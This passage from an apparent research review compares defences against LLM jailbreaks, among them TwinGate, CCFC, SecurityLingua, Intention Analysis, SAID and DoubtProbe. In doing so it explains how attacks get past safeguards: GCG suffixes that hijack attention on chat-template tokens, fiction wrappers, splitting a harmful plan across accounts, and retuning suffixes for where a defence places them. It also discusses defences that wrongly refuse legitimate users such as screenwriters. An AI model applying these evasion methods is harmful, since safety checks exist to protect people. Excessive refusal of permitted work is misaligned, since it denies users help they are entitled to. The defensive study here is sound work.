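Here r is the share of attack prompts from which the extractor recovers the harmful request, a is how often the target model answers a recovered request, and b is how often the attack succeeds when extraction fails.

Kim and Harris estimated *a* by giving the models plain AdvBench requests. Vicuna answered 4% of them (8% in Hu and colleagues' test), while Llama 2 and ChatGPT (the older GPT-3.5 Turbo) answered none. If *a* were also 4% for ReNeLLM prompts, an attack success rate of 42% would mean that extraction failed on at least 40% of them, and on more if some failures didn't let the attack through.

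Extraction may well fail that often on ReNeLLM, but a is probably also higher than 4%. The extractor correctly reduced one ReNeLLM prompt to a request to make a fraud tutorial video "with style", and Vicuna complied. The request was clearly harmful, but it wasn't worded like the direct questions and instructions in AdvBench. A model that refuses a standard list of harmful requests may still answer similar ones that are worded unusually, and an extractor that stays close to the user's words will pass that wording on.

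The problem also affects ChatGPT. It refused every plain AdvBench request, but 36% of ReNeLLM attacks on it were still counted as successful with Context Filtering in place. When a model judged the responses, the success rate was 8% for ChatGPT and 10% for Vicuna, so many of the apparent successes, but not all, were probably harmless answers.

Li and colleagues measured r more directly by checking whether the questions extracted from 100 jailbreak prompts had the same intent as the originals. When Vicuna did the extraction, 90% matched with the deletion stage and 82% without it, so deletion seems to help there. With Llama 2, only 51% matched, because the model often wrote an apology instead of restating the harmful question.

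Li and colleagues point out that a refusal at this stage also stops the attack. This is true of jailbreaks, and all 100 prompts in this test were jailbreaks. But an extractor that refuses to restate the question in a borderline prompt could deny a legitimate user an answer the target model would have given.

### Requests split into harmless parts

The core question sometimes looks harmless even when extraction works perfectly. An attacker can divide a harmful project into several questions, ask each one separately, and combine the answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, give the example of someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money. This person asks about circuit overloads, then outdated wiring, and then how electrical cords heat up, without ever asking about arson.

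A worried homeowner might ask any of these questions. Each is already its own core question, so a perfect extractor would return it unchanged, and the target model should answer it. The DSA attack in SENTINEL's tests put all the fragments into one prompt, where a defence could in principle reassemble them, but here the attacker can send the questions from different accounts, so reading a whole conversation does not reveal the plan either.

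TwinGate, the defence that Sun and colleagues built for this problem, compares each new request with earlier requests from all users. It uses two encoders, small models that turn a text into a list of numbers. The first represents the literal meaning of the request. If an earlier request was nearly identical, TwinGate repeats the decision it made then. Otherwise, it turns to the second encoder, which places requests that serve the same malicious plan close together, and blocks the new request if

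max over earlier requests j of (z · zⱼ) > threshold

where z is the second encoder's list of numbers for the new request and zⱼ is its list for an earlier one. The product is large when the two requests lie close together.

Training teaches the second encoder to place the parts of each malicious plan close together. It pushes harmless requests away from these clusters but doesn't pull them towards each other, so two harmless requests on the same subject should not look like parts of one plan. The training data also includes each plan's original, undivided request, which is in effect the plan's core question. Detection became substantially worse when Sun and colleagues left these requests out. Two parts of a plan may have almost nothing in common except their connection to the undivided request.

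TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the malicious plans it had not seen in training, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A model trained to recognise intent in one prompt at a time caught significantly fewer plans at the same rate of false alarms. Sun and colleagues made the test deliberately hard for such models by keeping only malicious plans whose parts each looked safe to the target model, but a capable attacker would select the parts in the same way.

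An automated splitting attack called CKA-Agent succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. The success rate reached only 18% even when the attacker used the second encoder's weights to keep new requests away from blocked ones. TwinGate cannot detect the first part of a new plan because it has no earlier part to compare it with. In one test, it first intervened on average between the second and third requests, when the attacker already had one or two answers.

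### What legitimate users lose

Li and colleagues tested RID on 800 instructions from Just-Eval, which scores answers from 1 to 5. The average score fell about 3% on Vicuna, from 4.344 to 4.217, and about 5% on Llama 2, from 4.445 to 4.233. Factual accuracy improved slightly on both models. The largest drop was in how engaging Llama 2's answers were, from 4.791 to 4.273. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to RID's focus on the key question, which seems plausible, because the question alone leaves out whatever the user said about tone, audience or purpose.

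These losses are small, but an average over 800 instructions can hide complete failures on a few of them, such as when extraction drops the report from a request like (c).

Context Filtering's extractor returned all 100 harmless test prompts exactly as the users had written them, and the win rates of the three target models did not change. The method therefore appears not to make answers to ordinary prompts worse. The test shows that the extractor can recognise such prompts as harmless, but it did not cover legitimate prompts that the extractor cuts down.

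The extractor would probably return request (c) unchanged, and request (d) too if it interprets "child process" correctly. For the phishing emails in (a) and (b), the result depends on whether the extractor treats the user's explanation as true. If it does, the full prompt reaches the target model. If not, the target model receives only the bare request, which it will probably refuse. The wrapper can still mislead the extractor, though it can no longer mislead the target model directly.

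Removing context can also make ordinary answers worse. When users in Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia test suggested the correct answer, the model did better than it did on the question alone. Rewriting the prompt removed this advantage. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that even seemingly irrelevant context can help. Asked to complete a sentence about the language spoken in Argentina, Llama 3.1 8B favoured words such as "love" and "football", as if the sentence were a metaphor. After a statement that Russian is the main language in Russia, the model's top answers shifted to Spanish. An extractor might delete the statement about Russia because it doesn't mention Argentina.

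### Training the model to disregard the wrapper

Consistency training aims for the same result by teaching a model to respond to a wrapped request as it does to the plain one. It needs no extractor because the developer has both versions from the start.

Irpan and colleagues tried two training methods. The first trains the model to write the same answer to the core question alone and to the full prompt. The second trains it to have similar internal activity on both prompts, over the text they share at the end. With the first method, an average of 5.7% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded across two sets of jailbreaks, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful. With the second method, 38.1% of attacks succeeded, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts.

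In the answer-matching method, the model writes its answers to the plain requests once, before training, and then learns to reproduce them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorise the surface of the examples and do poorly on new attacks. Their version, published in May 2026, uses two copies of the same model. The student reads the wrapped prompt and writes its own answer, which changes as training goes on. The teacher, which does not change, reads the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. Training reduces the difference

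δₜ = log p_student(token t | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(token t | plain request, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student starts to write a phishing email. The teacher, which would refuse the plain request, gives those words a low probability. This makes δ large, and training then makes the student less likely to write them.

Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions, and tested them on 100 others. Training reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 32% to 0% on Qwen3-4B, from 38% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 36% to 1% on gpt-oss-20b. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. This adaptive attack succeeded on 97% of harmful requests without a defence and on about 1% or fewer after on-policy training. The paper gives inconsistent average attack success rates for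 the older method: 5% in the results section, an implied 13% in the abstract and 87% in the introduction. The older method also reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the on-policy version preserved much more of its ability.

Consistency training doesn't need an extractor, but it still needs a model that refuses the plain request. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Irpan and colleagues note that if the model doesn't refuse, the method could make it consistently unsafe. Nor does the method obviously help with split requests, where the model is right to answer each part.

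Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text may learn to ignore too much. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, which is very close to request (a), the user asks for a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim into revealing bank details. Qwen3-8B wrote the scene after the older training but refused after the on-policy training. Han and colleagues count the refusal as a success because the prompt is a known jailbreak, but a screenwriter who needed the scene could send much the same prompt and would probably be refused too.

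## Putting the core question beside the full prompt

A target model that receives only the core question has neither the report it is asked to summarise in request (c) nor the bank trainer's reason for wanting a phishing email in request (b). Other designs keep the full prompt and add the core question to it. The full prompt includes any wrapper, so the added question has to outweigh the wrapper. Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia test suggests that this can be difficult, since their model answered less accurately from the original and rewritten prompts together than from the rewritten prompt alone.

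### The core-full-core prompt

CCFC's core-full-core track puts the core question before and after the full prompt. For request (c), the target model would receive something like "How to summarise the report below?", then the user's instruction and the report, then the same question again. This is clumsy, but the model has what it needs for the task. Hu and colleagues expect this order to emphasise the core request and to break "attack patterns that depend on specific prompt structures". These two separate effects lead to different predictions.

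A GCG suffix normally comes last in the user's text, but here a copy of the core question follows it. If the suffix only works at the end, the attack should fail whether the added text is the core question or a line of harmless filler. A DeepInception story does not depend on its exact position, so the change in position should not weaken it.

The other effect concerns attention, because the request now appears in plain words on both sides of the wrapper, which may help the model recognise it as harmful. This should weaken both suffixes and stories, provided the core question states the harm, while filler should make no difference.

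Three simple variations of the prompt would separate the two effects:

| Prompt | If only position matters | If only attention to the request matters |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt + filler | The suffix fails and the story works | Both work |
| Core question + full prompt | Both work | Both become weaker |
| Full prompt + core question | The suffix fails and the story works | Both become weaker |

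Hu and colleagues did not run these comparisons or report attack success for the core-full-core track alone. Their two printed examples don't distinguish between the two effects either. Either effect would explain the refusal of the prompt with the GCG suffix, and the core question in the video-game example still included the fiction.

### Why a suffix depends on its position

Chat systems add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the model's turn begins. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) that GCG suffixes work mainly through these tokens. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the text. Blocking the flow to the fixed tokens consistently stopped the attack, while blocking it to other parts did so only occasionally.

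Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the last of these fixed tokens. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including handwritten instructions to comply, and the harmful request contributed very little. In a core-full-core prompt, the second core question comes between the suffix and the fixed tokens. It gives the fixed tokens a plain statement of the request to draw on, but it doesn't block the suffix, because attention can reach back over any distance. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

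The success of an attack can depend on where its adversarial tokens are placed. In one experiment in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), GCG placed ten adversarial tokens in film reviews to mislead a small classifier. It succeeded 97% of the time with the tokens at the end, 58% with them nine-tenths of the way through, and 26% with them at the start. The effect may be smaller in a chat model, because a classifier's prediction is taken from the final position. Still, *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) shows that the same adversarial tokens can work on a chat model in one position and fail in another.

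The 58% figure is a reason for caution about CCFC. GCG apparently tuned the tokens for the position they occupied, whereas tests with fixed attacks use suffixes tuned for the end of the prompt. An attacker who knew about the core-full-core arrangement could tune a suffix for the middle.

### Attention to the request

Several kinds of jailbreak draw the model's attention away from the harmful request. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this with a ratio:

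attention rate = attention to the request inside the jailbreak ÷ attention to the request alone

While GCG tuned a suffix against Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate, measured just before the model wrote its first token, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. Any added text takes some attention from the rest of the prompt, because attention weights add up to 1. But the suffix stayed 60 tokens long throughout, so its length cannot explain the further fall.

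AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example conversations, had a similar effect. For these attacks, the researchers replaced different shares of the wrapper with the letter "x". The more of the original wrapper they left, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded.

Repeating the core question should have the opposite effect, since it gives the model two more places to find the request. The second copy also comes just before the answer begins, where Chowdhury and colleagues found that the signal of harm fades under role-play. This gives some reason to expect the core-full-core prompt to help against jailbreaks that use stories, as long as the extractor removes the fiction from the core question.

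A change in attention can also stop an attack without the model detecting harm. Hu, Chen and Ho built a defence that sharpens attention, so the model concentrates on fewer tokens. They point out that the model may concentrate on the wrapper instead of the request. The attack then fails because the answer is useless to the attacker, even though the model has not refused.

### What repetition does to ordinary answers

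Most language models process text in one direction, so their processing of each token cannot use later tokens. If a prompt puts a list before a question about it, the model processes the list without taking the question into account. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, addressed this by sending the whole prompt twice. They tested seven models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none.

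The gains were largest on tasks designed to show the effect. When asked to find the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21.33% to 97.33% accuracy with repetition. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. CCFC lacks such a control. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition brought five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties, perhaps because a model often begins its reasoning by restating the question.

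Later results follow the same pattern. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score by 3.09 points when the model had to answer directly, but by only 0.67 points with its default prompts. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not Claude Haiku. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined, possibly because the model started to copy the question instead of answering it. A core-full-core prompt states the request about three times, which is within that range.

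Given these studies, repetition itself is unlikely to spoil ordinary answers. However, they tested repeating the user's own words, usually the whole prompt. Leviathan and colleagues cite Shaier (2024), who repeated only the question and found no gain. CCFC also repeats only a question, which an extractor writes on the assumption that the user wants something harmful. If that extractor turned request (c) into "How to commit bank fraud?", the target model would receive the wrong question twice and might refuse to summarise the report.

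### Disrupting an attack by changing its text

Other defences disrupt the pattern of an attack without identifying the core question. Some paraphrase the prompt. Retokenisation keeps the words but splits them into tokens differently. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the target model on all of them and combines the results.

These methods disrupt the pattern without drawing attention to the request. Hu and colleagues tested the first two on Vicuna. SmoothLLM's figures come from *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), where the attack success rates without a defence differ somewhat from those of Hu and colleagues.

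| Attack success on Vicuna | GCG | AutoDAN | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Hu and colleagues) | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Retokenisation | 42% | 76% | 100% |
| No defence (Zhang and colleagues) | 83% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM | 8% | 98.5% | 96.4% |

All three defences greatly weakened the suffix attack but left the story attack about as successful as before. Changing a few words or characters leaves a story intact. CCFC as a whole stopped nearly all DeepInception attacks on the same model, so pattern disruption alone probably cannot explain its success. The repeated request, the core track or the harm check could be responsible.

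Changing the text can help an attack. SmoothLLM raised AutoDAN's success rate from 44% to 71.5% on Llama 2, and retokenisation raised DeepInception's from 10% to 40%. Some of the increase may be confused answers that contain no refusal phrase. The changes may also obscure the words that would have led the model to refuse. SmoothLLM did better on some larger models, cutting DeepInception's success rate from 94.4% to 51% on DeepSeek 67B.

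AlcaTRAz, published in September 2026, uses a fixed rule that it has learned instead of making random changes. The rule selects several positions in the prompt, each defined as a fraction of its length, and inserts punctuation before a word, after it or on both sides. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, found the rule with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates. Each candidate received the score

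fitness = −(sum of compliance scores) − 0.01 × (sum of relative increases in prompt length)

A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no useful answer) to 10 (full compliance with the harmful request). The search ran for 105 generations and tried 50 rules per generation on 230 training prompts, for a total of about 1.2 million runs. After the search, the defence needs very little compute because it edits the prompt once and runs the target model once.

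Reš and colleagues tested the rule on 33 open models with 22 types of attack. The average compliance score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. On 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora, the average score for answering fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. AlcaTRAz had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of model-attack pairs, ahead of three other defences. One of these, the safety classifier Llama Guard, allowed far fewer harmful answers but also blocked most of the Quora questions.

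These results go further than the table above suggests, since some of the largest improvements were on attacks that use ciphers or a misleading context. The scoring may partly explain this. A barely useful answer receives 1 or 2, so the inserted punctuation may have confused the models instead of making them refuse. The rule also did poorly against a suffix tuned by random search, where the median score was still 8. Reš and colleagues suggest that an attacker can retune such a suffix, but their attacks were fixed, so retuning cannot explain this result.

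They did not test attackers who know the rule, and they cite work in which such attacks had success rates above 95% against SmoothLLM in most cases. They also did not compare their learned rule with SmoothLLM or random insertion, so it is unclear whether the rule is any better than random punctuation.

### SecurityLingua

SecurityLingua leaves the user's text unchanged and adds the extracted request to the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave. Its extractor is Li and colleagues' word-deleting classifier, introduced earlier. An encoder represents each word i in its context as a list of numbers hᵢ. A final layer converts this list into two probabilities:

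(probability of keeping word i, probability of discarding it) = softmax(W hᵢ + b)

Training sets W and b and adjusts the encoder. If a word has several tokens, the classifier averages their probabilities so that it keeps or deletes the whole word.

About 122,000 of the 221,000 training examples are benign and about 100,000 are malicious. Each example pairs a long prompt with a short version, and the classifier needs a label for every word of the long prompt. For each word of the short version, in order, the labelling procedure searches the long prompt for a close match, working outwards from the previous match, and labels the matching word "keep". Li and colleagues then removed the 5% of examples whose short versions contained the largest share of new words, and the 10% whose labels seemed least accurate. Unlike CCFC's extractor, this classifier has learned from many benign prompts what a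 benign request looks like.

The text that the classifier keeps goes into the system prompt after the words "The user wants you to". For the role-play about trading in forbidden goods, the target model therefore receives a system prompt saying that the user wants a plan for selling illegal goods, followed by the full role-play.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 questions from four standard tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics. Erase-and-check, one of the defences they compared, deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety check on each shortened version.

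| Defence | Average attack success | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 refusals on the standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 69.7 | not reported |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 58.0 | 4.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 69.3 | 3.8% |
| Intention Analysis | 10% | 71.1 | 0% |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 72.0 | 0% |

SecurityLingua added an average of 32 tokens (about 11% of the prompt's length) and 25 milliseconds per prompt. SmoothLLM added 4,260 tokens and took between half a second and two seconds longer, depending on whether its copies ran in parallel or one after another.

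The results behind the 35% average vary widely. In half of the twelve pairs of model and attack, the attack succeeded 4% of the time or less even without a defence. Handwritten jailbreaks never succeeded, so the test can't measure how well SecurityLingua stops them. Among the attacks that did work, SecurityLingua cut PAIR's success rate from 71% to 0% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4, and cut a random-search attack's success rate from 78% to 3% on GPT-4.

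These figures are good evidence for the attention effect. SecurityLingua does not rewrite the attack, and the system prompt comes before the user's text, so a suffix stays at the end. A change of position therefore cannot explain why GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 47% to 0%. The drop seems to come from stating the request, and perhaps partly from the authority of the system prompt.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where GPT-4's score rose from 50.5 to 57.5, while its other three scores rose by one point or less. Li and colleagues suggest that stating the intention first may help the model, which would fit the results on repetition. But mathematics problems are a poor guide to borderline prompts, and none of the four tests contains many of those.

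Placing the request in the system prompt also carries a risk, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's text, and this puts words the user chose into it. The classifier can mistakenly keep part of an attacker's excuse, as it did with "theoretical" in the forbidden-goods example. An attacker who learned what the classifier tends to keep might write a prompt whose extract sounds harmless or reads like an instruction from the developer. The opening "The user wants you to" should limit the damage, because it presents the extract as the user's wish. Li and colleagues do not test such an attack, so the size of the risk is unknown. CCFC avoids this risk by keeping the core question in the user's part of the conversation.

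### Intention Analysis

Intention Analysis has the target model state the core question itself, in two steps.

1. The model receives an instruction to identify the essential intention behind the query, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, followed by the full prompt. It has to begin with a set phrase and must not answer the query yet.

2. The model receives a second instruction, to answer the query while keeping to its safety rules. The full prompt and the model's own statement of the intention are still in view.

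The input for the final answer is therefore

first instruction + full prompt + stated intention + second instruction

As in the core-full-core prompt, a restatement of the request follows the full prompt, so an attacker's suffix no longer comes last. The second instruction adds a safety reminder, which CCFC does not have.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, Intention Analysis cut the average success rate of five attacks from 79% to 2.85%. It cut DeepInception's success rate from 90% to 0%, while SmoothLLM failed completely against that attack. Response time rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. Tests disagree about how much Intention Analysis reduces usefulness. A one-pass version uses less compute, and on a set of jailbreaks called SAP200 it worked nearly as well as the two-step version for Vicuna-13B. On the weaker ChatGLM-6B, however, it let 39% of attacks through, compared with about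 6% for the two-step version.

It is less clear how much the stated intention contributes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the intentions with a placeholder or random tokens, and attack success on a set of DAN prompts still stayed below 10%. They attribute this to the format of the conversation. The safety reminder in the second instruction, which stayed in place, is another likely cause. Correct intentions improved the results but were evidently not essential.

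Correctly identifying the intention also doesn't guarantee a refusal. In one comparison, MPT-30B, an older open model, identified the intention behind nearly all of the jailbreaks but still gave harmful responses to 19.3% of them, compared with only 0.3% for Vicuna-7B.

Intention Analysis is also weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025), PAIR made 15 parallel attempts in each of up to three rounds, and one fully harmful answer counted as a success. With Intention Analysis in place, PAIR succeeded on 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 60% of those to GPT-4.1 mini and 89% of those to Qwen2.5 7B. DeepInception, which uses a single fixed story template, succeeded on none.

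Yeo and colleagues therefore trained the models to state the intention behind each request before answering it. For each of 100 jailbreak prompts, a larger model received the wrapped and plain requests and explained how the first concealed the second. The training data also contained several times as many harmless prompts, with neutral statements of intention, so that the models would not learn to refuse whenever they stated an intention. After this training, PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to Llama, 40% of those to GPT-4.1 mini and 22% of those to Qwen.

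Yeo and colleagues also tested the stated intentions on models without this training. They took PAIR prompts that had already obtained fully harmful answers, left the wrappers unchanged, and added the trained models' statements of intention as context. Attack success fell substantially on Llama and almost to zero on GPT-4.1 mini, but only a little on Qwen. They think this is probably because Qwen's original safety training was weaker, so it was less likely to refuse even when the harmful intention was stated. This experiment is the most direct test of whether stating the request beside a natural-language wrapper can restore refusals, although the statements also explain how the prompt conceals the request, which a core question does not.

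## Deciding which answer to release

CCFC runs the target model twice on the same request, so it has two answers and needs a rule for what to show the user. Hu and colleagues use a "double safety check":

1. If the target model refused in either the core track or the core-full-core track, the user gets a stock refusal.
2. Otherwise, a classifier labels both answers safe or unsafe. If it labels either one unsafe, the user gets the stock refusal.
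3. If both answers pass, the user gets the core-full-core answer.

If either track produces a refusal or a harmful answer, the defence therefore releases neither answer. The order of the first two steps affects only the amount of computation, because a refusal found in step 1 makes the harm check unnecessary.

Checking the core answer for harm helps show whether the request is harmful, even though the user never sees that answer. If the target model writes something harmful when it sees only the core question, the request itself is probably harmful, whatever the other track produced. This matters for a model like Vicuna, which answers some harmful requests even when they are stated plainly.

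The rule also limits how much context can help a legitimate user. The full prompt can lead the core-full-core track to refuse, but it cannot overrule a refusal in the core track. For the bank trainer in request (b), the core question is "How to write a phishing email?", which the target model will probably refuse. The trainer's explanation reaches the model only in the other track, so it cannot reverse that refusal. In CCFC, context can improve an answer only when the model would also answer the core question alone.

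Request (c) could fail for a different reason. If the target model is asked how to summarise "the report below" but isn't given the report, it might reply "I'm sorry, I cannot see a report." Hu and colleagues list "I'm sorry..." and "I cannot provide..." among the refusals their detector looks for. If the detector only matches phrases, it will treat this reply as a refusal, and CCFC will discard a good summary from the other track. Requests for a letter of apology could fail in the same way, since most drafts would contain "I'm sorry". CCFC barely changed Vicuna's average score on ordinary instructions, so such mistakes can't have been common there.

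### An attack that only the harm check stopped

In the video-game example described earlier, the extractor left the fiction in the core question. The fiction therefore reached both tracks, and it appeared three times in the core-full-core prompt. Hu and colleagues' log gives these results:

| Track | Refused? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Core | No | No |
| Core-full-core | No | Yes |

Only one label from the classifier kept the harmful answer from the user. If the classifier had missed the harmful answer, CCFC would have released it and withheld the harmless one, because CCFC always gives priority to the core-full-core answer.

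A different rule could release the core answer when only the core-full-core answer fails. In this case, the user would have received harmless advice instead of a refusal. But the system would then be answering a prompt that had already produced something harmful, and would rely on the classifier being right that the core answer was harmless. Hu and colleagues chose the more cautious rule.

### How the errors combine

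Suppose the core track wrongly blocks a share *a* of legitimate requests, and the core-full-core track wrongly blocks a share *b*. Each share includes both refusals by the target model and mistakes by the harm check. CCFC blocks a request if either track does, so

combined false refusals = a + b − (share blocked by both tracks)

The share blocked by both tracks is at least zero and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The combined rate therefore lies between the larger of the two and their sum. If the tracks make their mistakes independently, the share blocked by both is *ab*, and the combined rate is

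1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With rates of 3% and 2%, this gives 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.94%, just under their sum of 5%. If the core-full-core track blocks only requests that the core track also blocks, the combined rate stays at 3%.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the same limits for a group of classifiers in which any one can raise the alarm. For *k* independent classifiers to have a combined false-alarm rate of α, each one needs a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). With two classifiers and a combined rate of 5%, that is about 2.5% each. The stricter threshold makes each classifier miss more. In CCFC, only the harm check might have a threshold to adjust, because the target model's training determines how often it refuses.

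Extra checks may also bring little benefit. In the same paper, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases and the best pair detected 48, but adding a third classifier did not increase detections. The false-alarm rate can only stay the same or rise with each added classifier.

An attack has to get through both of CCFC's tracks, but the tracks are not independent, because both contain the same core question. If they were independent and each let through 10% of attacks, only 1% would get through both. Suppose instead that the extractor fails on 10% of attacks, and each track lets an attack through exactly when the extractor fails. The same 10% then get through both tracks, so the second track doubles the work without stopping any more attacks.

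The truth is probably somewhere in between. A GCG suffix, for example, reaches the target model directly in the core-full-core track, but it can affect the core track only by misleading the extractor. If the extractor leaves out the harmful part of a request, though, the core track will usually produce a harmless answer and pass. Protection then depends on the harm check and the core-full-core track, where the wrapper is still present. The video-game attack came close to this case because its core question was mild enough to get harmless advice.

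### What CCFC costs to run

An undefended system calls the target model once per request. CCFC needs up to five calls: one to extract the core question, two to write the answers, and up to two for the harm check. If either track refuses, CCFC can skip the harm check, which reduces the total to three.

Extraction has to come first, because both tracks need the core question. The two answers can then run in parallel, and so can the two harm checks. The user's waiting time is roughly

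extraction + slower of the two answers + one harm check

Extraction should be quick because it produces a single line. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation, which includes generating two complete answers. The user also cannot read the answer as the model writes it, because the harm check has to run on it first.

The number of extra calls is constant, unlike in defences that make many copies of a prompt, so Hu and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal. But four extra calls would still be expensive for a large service. A system could save some of this cost by stopping one track as soon as the other refuses, since models usually refuse at the start of an answer.

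### SAID tests the request, then answers the original prompt

SAID, published in October 2025, avoids writing two full answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, use the extracted request only to decide whether the target model should answer the full prompt:

1. The target model reads the user's prompt between two instructions and states the user's aim in one sentence. If the prompt is longer than 500 tokens, SAID divides it into parts, such as the beginning, middle and end, and extracts an aim from each.
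2. SAID puts a short "safety prefix" before each aim and sends the result to the target model, which writes at most 100 tokens in reply.
3. If any reply contains a refusal phrase, SAID refuses the whole request. Otherwise, the target model answers the original prompt, unchanged.

The extraction instructions tell the model to ignore stories and justifications. Unlike CCFC's instructions, they do not mention harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that warning a model about safety makes it too likely to treat ordinary requests as harmful.

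The researchers chose the safety prefix for each model by testing 16 candidates on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For Guanaco, an open model with weak safety training, the best was "Can I", which doesn't mention safety either. With this prefix, Guanaco refused 95.3% of the harmful prompts and handled 99% of the harmless ones properly. With a prefix that presented the request as part of a creative writing project, it refused only 20.7% of the harmful prompts. A few words of fictional framing can therefore undo much of the benefit of extraction, as happened when CCFC's extractor kept the video game.

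SAID was tested on five models with up to six attacks. The attacks included SAP30, a set of prompts written with a language model's help, and SIJ, which imitates the formatting that marks the start of the model's own answer. A judge model scored answers for harm from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives averages, along with Just-Eval scores for the quality of ordinary answers. Intention Analysis is the two-step defence described earlier.

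| Model | Harm, no defence | Harm, Intention Analysis | Harm, SAID | Quality, no defence | Quality, Intention Analysis | Quality, SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.97 |
| Llama 3 8B (four attacks) | 1.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

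SAID and Intention Analysis were about equally safe except on Guanaco, where SAID did much better. SAID also preserved more of the quality of ordinary answers on all four models with quality scores, as one would expect from a defence that leaves the full prompt unchanged once it has decided to answer. SAID increased the average time per token by 4% to 34%, while Intention Analysis roughly doubled it.

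SAID's rule for combining results has the same weakness as CCFC's. If the target model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless aims, and SAID extracts three aims from a long prompt, the false refusal rate could approach 3%. The parts of a long prompt may also be unclear on their own. If the report in request (c) is about bank fraud, its middle section is separated from the instruction to summarise it, and the target model might infer that the user wants to know how the fraud worked.

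The list of refusal phrases includes single words such as "cannot", "unable" and "sorry". A correct reply to request (d) might explain that a user cannot stop a process without permission. If "cannot" appeared in the first 100 tokens, SAID would refuse the programmer's question.

SAID does not check the final answer for harm. If the target model answers every extracted aim, it then receives the original jailbreak with its wrapper intact. This could happen with an attack like the video-game one, where the target model answered the core question. CCFC's extra calls therefore provide some protection that SAID lacks.

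### DoubtProbe checks the prompt while the model answers

DoubtProbe, from June 2026, starts the target model on the full prompt immediately and holds back the answer while it checks the prompt. The checks take four model calls:

1. The first call turns the prompt into a structured summary, which lists the task, the user's goal, and the blocks of text, code or data in the prompt.
2. The second rewrites the request from this summary alone, without seeing the prompt.
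3. The third compares the rewritten request with the original and objects if important details are missing, whether or not they look harmful.
4. The fourth audits the original prompt and objects if it asks for practical help with something harmful.

If either the comparison or the audit objects, DoubtProbe discards the answer and refuses. Otherwise, it releases the answer to the full prompt.

When CCFC's extractor misses a hidden request, the core track gets a harmless question and probably passes. DoubtProbe's comparison instead treats the missing material as a sign that something is hidden in the prompt. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the prompt hid a harmful goal in a code-completion task. The rewritten request kept little more than a general description of the code, so the comparison flagged the prompt, which the audit alone had let through.

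This could cause trouble for request (c). The summary contains only a preview of each block of text, so the rewritten request cannot include the whole report, and the comparison is instructed to object when quoted text or data is missing. Yin and colleagues measured false refusals on AlpacaEval and OR-Bench, which consist mostly of short requests, so their results are weak evidence about long documents.

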